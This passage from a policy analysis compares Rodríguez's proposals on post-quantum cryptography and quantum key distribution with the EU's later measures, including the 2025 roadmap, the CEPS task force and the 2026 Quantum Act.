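QKD has a much larger role in the second paper. In 2023 Rodríguez treated it as promising but at an early stage, and worried that it was a distraction. In 2025 she wanted a "dual roadmap" covering both PQC and QKD, and predicted that quantum networks would be "fundamental" to secure communication between governments and even armed forces. Her account of the technology had hardly changed, and the boxes comparing the two methods are nearly identical in the two papers. She still accepted that QKD was not ready and expected no returns for at least five years, which means 2030 or later. Yet she asked for PQC and QKD to be used together during the Commission term that ends in 2029.

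### PQC and QKD compared

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) keeps the structure of today's encryption but replaces its underlying mathematical problem with one that quantum computers are not known to be able to solve. In quantum key distribution (QKD), one side sends single particles of light, each in a particular quantum state, and the other side measures them. An eavesdropper who measures the particles in transit disturbs them, so the two sides compare a sample of their results over an ordinary connection. If the sample shows no sign of disturbance, they turn the remaining results into a shared key and use it to encrypt the message by ordinary means.

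| | PQC | QKD |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Runs on ordinary computers, often after a software update | Needs special light sources and detectors, and a fibre or satellite link |
| Cost | Lower, though some methods slow systems down | Very high, for both purchase and upkeep |
| Range | No limit of its own | About 200 km by Rodríguez's account; commercial systems typically reach about 100 km |
| Trusted nodes | None | Needed beyond that range; each one holds the key in readable form |
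| Authentication | Post-quantum signatures show who is at the other end | Needs a key shared in advance, or post-quantum signatures |
| Proof of security | None; depends on problems that experts believe are hard | Physics gives a proof in theory, but real devices differ from the theory |

In January 2024 the French, German, Dutch and Swedish authorities (ANSSI, BSI, NLNCSA and the Swedish Armed Forces) firmly favoured PQC over QKD. Their *Position Paper on Quantum Key Distribution* concludes that QKD is usable only in a few niche cases. The agencies knew of no QKD protocol that had gone through a proper standardisation process, and of no complete security proof for a practical one. They also pointed out that eavesdropping on a QKD link interrupts it, so an attacker who cannot read the messages can still block them. They want PQC prioritised and combined with established methods, so that an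 attacker has to break both.

The American position is similar. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Resources* calls QKD a partial solution because it does not show who sent the key. It adds that trusted nodes increase the risk from insiders and that hardware is harder to update than software. The NSA does not recommend QKD for national security systems unless these limits are overcome. This is awkward for EuroQCI because the EU intends it partly for government communication.

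Rodríguez reports these objections and accepts many of them, but replies that the two methods complement each other. PQC is urgent and available, but someone may find a way to break it, and an attacker could then read PQC-protected data harvested years earlier. QKD would be a second line of defence. It does have an advantage here, because a recording of the ordinary messages in a properly run QKD exchange does not reveal the key, whereas a recorded PQC key exchange contains a mathematical problem that an attacker might one day solve.

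But QKD's advantage is narrower than it sounds. The key usually goes into an ordinary cipher, which an attacker could still try to break, and every trusted node has to remain uncompromised. QKD may also need PQC for authentication, while PQC can work without QKD. Combining several mathematical methods gives the agencies a cheaper safeguard. Still, the French agency ANSSI accepts in *Should Quantum Key Distribution be Used for Secure Communications?* that QKD might serve as an extra defence on links between two fixed points. That supports using QKD on a few special links and researching it further, but it falls well short of supporting a roadmap that gives QKD and PQC equal weight.

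### Does QKD protect every layer of a network?

Rodríguez's strongest claim for QKD is that it protects "all layers" of a network, while PQC protects only the data layer. She uses a standard model that divides a network into seven layers, from the physical cable at the bottom to the applications people use at the top.

The claim does not hold. QKD can reveal interference with the light on one link, a protection at the physical layer that PQC does not offer. It also supplies a key, but it does not check the software at either end, choose a safe route for the data or stop someone from logging in with a stolen password. It also adds a weakness at the physical layer, since disturbing the light is enough to block the connection.

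She also understates what PQC can do. Encryption can operate at several layers, depending on the protocol that uses it. For example, engineers can build PQC into IPSec, which encrypts traffic at the network layer and which her own 2023 paper lists among the systems that quantum computers threaten. Neither method would have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because a malicious update is just as harmful when it arrives over a secure link.

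## What has the EU done since, and how do the proposals compare?

The EU now has much of what Rodríguez asked for: a joint plan for moving to post-quantum cryptography (PQC), a group of national experts and, since November 2026, a draft law with rules for public buyers. But its deadlines are later than hers, and it plans PQC and quantum key distribution (QKD) separately. The widest gap is in funding for organisations that have to replace their encryption.

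| Rodríguez's proposal | What the EU did | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| EU action plan with goals and dates (2023) | Commission recommendation, April 2024; member states' roadmap, June 2025 | Neither is binding |
| Expert group within ENISA (2023) | PQC group within the NIS Cooperation Group | Sits with the member states |
| Priority sectors from the NIS 2 Directive (2025) | Priority for high-risk uses | Risk counts for more than sector |
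| Essential operators and public administrations protected by end of 2027 (2025) | High-risk uses by end of 2030, medium-risk uses by 2035 | At least three years later |
| One roadmap for PQC and QKD (2025) | Roadmap for PQC; separate plans for quantum networks | Two tracks |
| Quantum-safe encryption as a condition of public contracts (2025) | Proposed in the Quantum Act, November 2026 | Some purchases only, and not yet law |
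| Money from InvestEU and Digital Europe (2025) | Proposed fund that invests in technology companies | Does not pay users to migrate |

### A plan and a group of experts

On 11 April 2024, nine months after Rodríguez's first paper, the European Commission (2024) adopted Recommendation 2024/1101 on the move to PQC. The Commission wanted member states and their public sectors to move together, following a joint roadmap with "clear goals, milestones, and timelines", as Stieffatre reported in *European Commission publishes recommendation on post-quantum cryptography*. This is close to the action plan Rodríguez had proposed. Her 2025 paper overstates the recommendation's force by describing the Commission as "mandating" national strategies, since EU recommendations are not binding.

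Rodríguez wanted the experts to meet within ENISA. The European Commission instead recommended a work stream in the NIS Cooperation Group, according to its report *A Coordinated Implementation Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025). This probably suited France, Germany and the Netherlands, whose agencies were already publishing guidance and running trials. It did less for the small states Rodríguez worried about, because a group of national agencies depends on the staff those agencies can spare.

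Rodríguez also criticized the recommendation for using only the coordinating group from the NIS 2 system. She argued that the directive already lists critical sectors and sets duties that the EU could extend to quantum threats.

### Later deadlines, and priority by risk

The member states completed their roadmap in June 2025. The European Commission's *EU reinforces its cybersecurity with post-quantum cryptography* (2025) calls for every member state to start its transition by the end of 2026 and for critical infrastructure to have PQC no later than the end of 2030. Medium-risk uses have until 2035.

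On its PQC policy page, the European Commission applies the 2030 date to "high-risk use cases" instead of critical infrastructure. These only partly overlap. A hospital is critical infrastructure, but the web page listing its visiting hours needs no secrecy. A small archive may be on no list of critical sectors and still hold files that must stay secret for decades. Sorting by risk therefore fits Mosca's rule better than sorting by sector, because how long secrecy is needed depends on the data. Rodríguez's sector list has a practical advantage, though, because the authorities already know who is on it and can check on them.

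Her own deadline for essential operators and public administrations was the end of 2027, three years earlier. The later date leaves everything these bodies send under the old encryption between 2027 and 2030 open to harvest attacks. It is unclear whether they could have met the earlier one.

In January 2026 the Commission proposed adding PQC to NIS 2. According to *The EU Just Proposed Including Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) in NIS2* (2026), a new Article 7(2)(k) would require member states to include policies for the transition to PQC in their national cybersecurity strategies. The law firm COBALT notes that the amendment keeps the 2030 and 2035 targets and puts no direct duty on companies. Rodríguez also wanted to use NIS 2, but to place the duty on operators.

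### The CEPS task force

CEPS launched its task force on the transition in April 2025, three months after Rodríguez's second paper. She was one of its three rapporteurs, and Mosca sat on the advisory board. The task force met five times and ended with 31 members. These were eleven private organisations, eleven EU institutions and agencies, seven universities and think tanks, a national research agency and a civil society organisation. CEPS says the members did not necessarily agree on every recommendation, and Rodríguez is not among the final report's authors, so the group's texts are poor evidence of her own views.

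The group sent its comments on the roadmap in September 2025. In CEPS's *Task Force comments to the NIS Cooperation Group* (2025), it supported the dates and thought 2035 was a good choice for completing the transition. Its main criticism was that the roadmap left the initiative to each member state, did not explain how to harmonise their approaches, and set no consequences for states that fell behind. Rodríguez had raised much the same problem about EU privacy law in 2022.

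The task force also saw a bottleneck in technical standards, which her papers hardly discuss. Many hundreds of the standards that industries share need the new cryptography, and engineers had adapted only a handful. A power company can't easily install a method that its industry's standard does not yet include. The group therefore wanted the roadmap to state that its dates apply to systems in use, so that standards bodies and manufacturers would know they have to finish earlier. Web browsing is much further along. Cloudflare reported that over 40% of the secure web requests it received already used PQC. A few browser makers and server companies can change a large part of the web with software updates.

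The task force was more cautious than Rodríguez on two points. She wanted operators to certify that they were protected and wanted quantum-safe encryption included in the EU's certification scheme, while the task force warned that too much emphasis on certification could keep the best products from succeeding. She also proposed an EU-wide database of vulnerable infrastructure. The task force thought a complete inventory of cryptography might overwhelm even a single organisation, and suggested starting with the most important applications. But it proposed a public-private observatory under ENISA to follow the transition and recommend earlier dates if necessary, similar to the expert group Rodríguez suggested there in 2023.

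The final report followed in December 2025. According to the report, earlier changes of security standards took 10 to 15 years. At that pace, a migration that started in 2025 would finish between 2035 and 2040. The report also cites an ENISA survey of more than 1,350 organisations in all 27 member states, in which only 4% had invested in PQC. On these numbers, Rodríguez's 2027 deadline was hardly achievable, even though it covered only sensitive information, and 2030 also looks difficult to meet. But the estimate comes from past migrations without a comparable deadline, so a determined effort might be faster.

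CEPS also found that the EU still lacked a unified framework like the American one, which had been Rodríguez's complaint in 2023.

### Public contracts and money in the Quantum Act

The Commission proposed the Quantum Act on 25 November 2026. Its public procurement rules come closest to what Rodríguez had asked for. Some public IT contracts would have to require compatibility with PQC and cryptographic agility, according to ICTjournal's *L’UE veut accélérer l’industrialisation des technologies quantiques* (2026). The rule covers certain digital purchases by public administrations under NIS 2, according to GeekRadar's *Europe’s Quantum Act has a €50 billion target* (2026). It would apply to procurement procedures that begin six months after the law enters into force. Where no suitable product exists, the Commission expects a documented migration plan.

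This would be a clear improvement on the 2025 roadmap, which only advised member states to consider PQC in future procurement, but it would still be late by Rodríguez's standards. If the act takes two years to pass, as the first Chips Act roughly did, the rule will apply from about the spring of 2029. A ministry could sign a ten-year contract in 2028 without asking for PQC and be tied to that supplier until 2038, which is the situation she warned about.

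The Commission could also set binding deadlines for the move to PQC, ICTjournal reports. That would partly answer the task force's criticism, though it is unclear how soon the Commission would use the power or what penalties would follow.

The act offers less on funding. It sets aside no money for research or companies and leaves this to the EU's next long-term budget, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* The €50 billion in many headlines is the target size of a separate Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which quantum companies would share with chips, AI, cybersecurity and biotechnology. The fund would buy stakes in businesses, which may help a company that makes encryption products. A public hospital that needs to replace its encryption could not raise money this way because it has no shares to sell.

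Rodríguez at least aimed her proposal at the right people, since she wanted existing EU programmes to help public bodies and companies make the change. This can be expensive. The CEPS task force mentions hundreds of millions of dollars for a complete transition at one big bank.

The act's procurement rules matter more for her present job. Stanciuc reports that public bodies could buy quantum technology only from EU-controlled companies, with an exception for partners whose home countries have agreements with the EU. The rule would also cover subcontractors, and the Commission could require certain critical parts to come from EU-controlled suppliers. This approach resembles the sovereignty with trusted partners that Rodríguez defended in 2022. It would also favour European component makers like those she now represents at ImpaQT, as long as no foreign investor controls them.

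### Separate plans for PQC and QKD

The EU did not adopt the dual roadmap. Its June 2025 roadmap covers post-quantum cryptography, while the Quantum Europe Strategy of July 2025 covers quantum networks. The Quantum Act, if it passes, would also cover these networks and support shared communication infrastructure. It would create a Quantum Strategy Board of Commission and member state representatives to coordinate their programmes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Quantum Act to target encryption, supply chains, and new investment push* (2026). The board might bring the two plans together.

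Rodríguez's point about coordination has support from the CEPS task force, which worried that separate roadmaps for PQC and quantum communication could lead to incompatible requirements and asked the Commission to align their dates. But the task force put PQC at the centre and saw QKD as an addition for a few high-security settings. A bank, for example, might use QKD between its two main data centres but would protect its customers' online banking with PQC. The task force also warned that the opportunity cost of overemphasising QKD could be significant, and mentioned EuroQCI in that context. Its view is closer to Rodríguez's 2023 paper than to her 2025 one.

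### What if post-quantum cryptography proves weak?

Rodríguez justified the dual roadmap partly by warning that someone might one day break PQC. That warning deserves attention because, according to Otto, Anthropic's results weaken the mathematics behind two of the new standards, though they do not break them in practice.

Much of PQC relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds, so this problem can protect a secret. Two of the American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with extra structure. The structure makes them faster, but it also gives attackers a pattern they could try to exploit.

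The CEPS task force saw ML-KEM and ML-DSA as the main realistic options for industry and wanted the EU roadmap to fully embrace both. Both rely on structured lattices, so a practical attack on these could affect much of Europe's transition at once.

This is a strong reason for cryptographic agility. If someone found such an attack, organisations might need longer keys or a different method at short notice. Those that can swap methods easily would have a manageable update, while the rest could face another migration lasting years. Agility also requires an alternative method. For signatures, SLH-DSA, a NIST standard that does not use lattices, is already available. Key agreement is harder, because the CEPS task force did not expect HQC, an alternative based on error-correcting codes, to be standardised and widely available in time for the EU's dates.

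Agility cannot protect traffic that an attacker has already copied, which is the best argument for adding a second layer of protection now. The usual combination of PQC with elliptic curves would not help if a quantum computer could break both. QKD could help on some links. So could a secret key that both sides exchange in advance, for example by courier. The task force suggested this for critical systems, and it needs no quantum hardware. The risk of a weakness in PQC is therefore a reason to consider a second layer, but it does not show that QKD is the best one, and most internet users could not use QKD.

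### Did Rodríguez influence EU policy?

No official EU document citing either EPC paper has been found. The Commission's recommendation came after the first paper and the roadmap came after the second, but this does not show influence, because national agencies were asking for similar steps. In January 2024, four of them urged giving priority to PQC, and later that year partners from 18 member states signed a joint statement on the transition. The member states considered the German agency BSI's assessment of progress in quantum computing when they set the roadmap's dates. Work on the roadmap was already under way when Rodríguez published the second paper in January 2025.

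The agencies also wanted most of what the EU has done in line with her proposals. Her later view of how much weight to give QKD clearly differed from theirs, and the EU's plan is closer to the agencies' position.

The task force is a more plausible channel of influence. It dated its comments 29 September 2025, the last day of the NIS Cooperation Group's survey on the roadmap. The European Commission's *EU Roadmap on Post-Quantum Cryptography*, published in September 2026, reports that the group then wrote answers to frequent questions on topics including hybrid schemes, national roadmaps and the EU's role. The task force had raised all three. But the survey drew 97 submissions, and 63 respondents asked for clarification, so there is no way to tell how much difference the task force made, let alone one of its rapporteurs.
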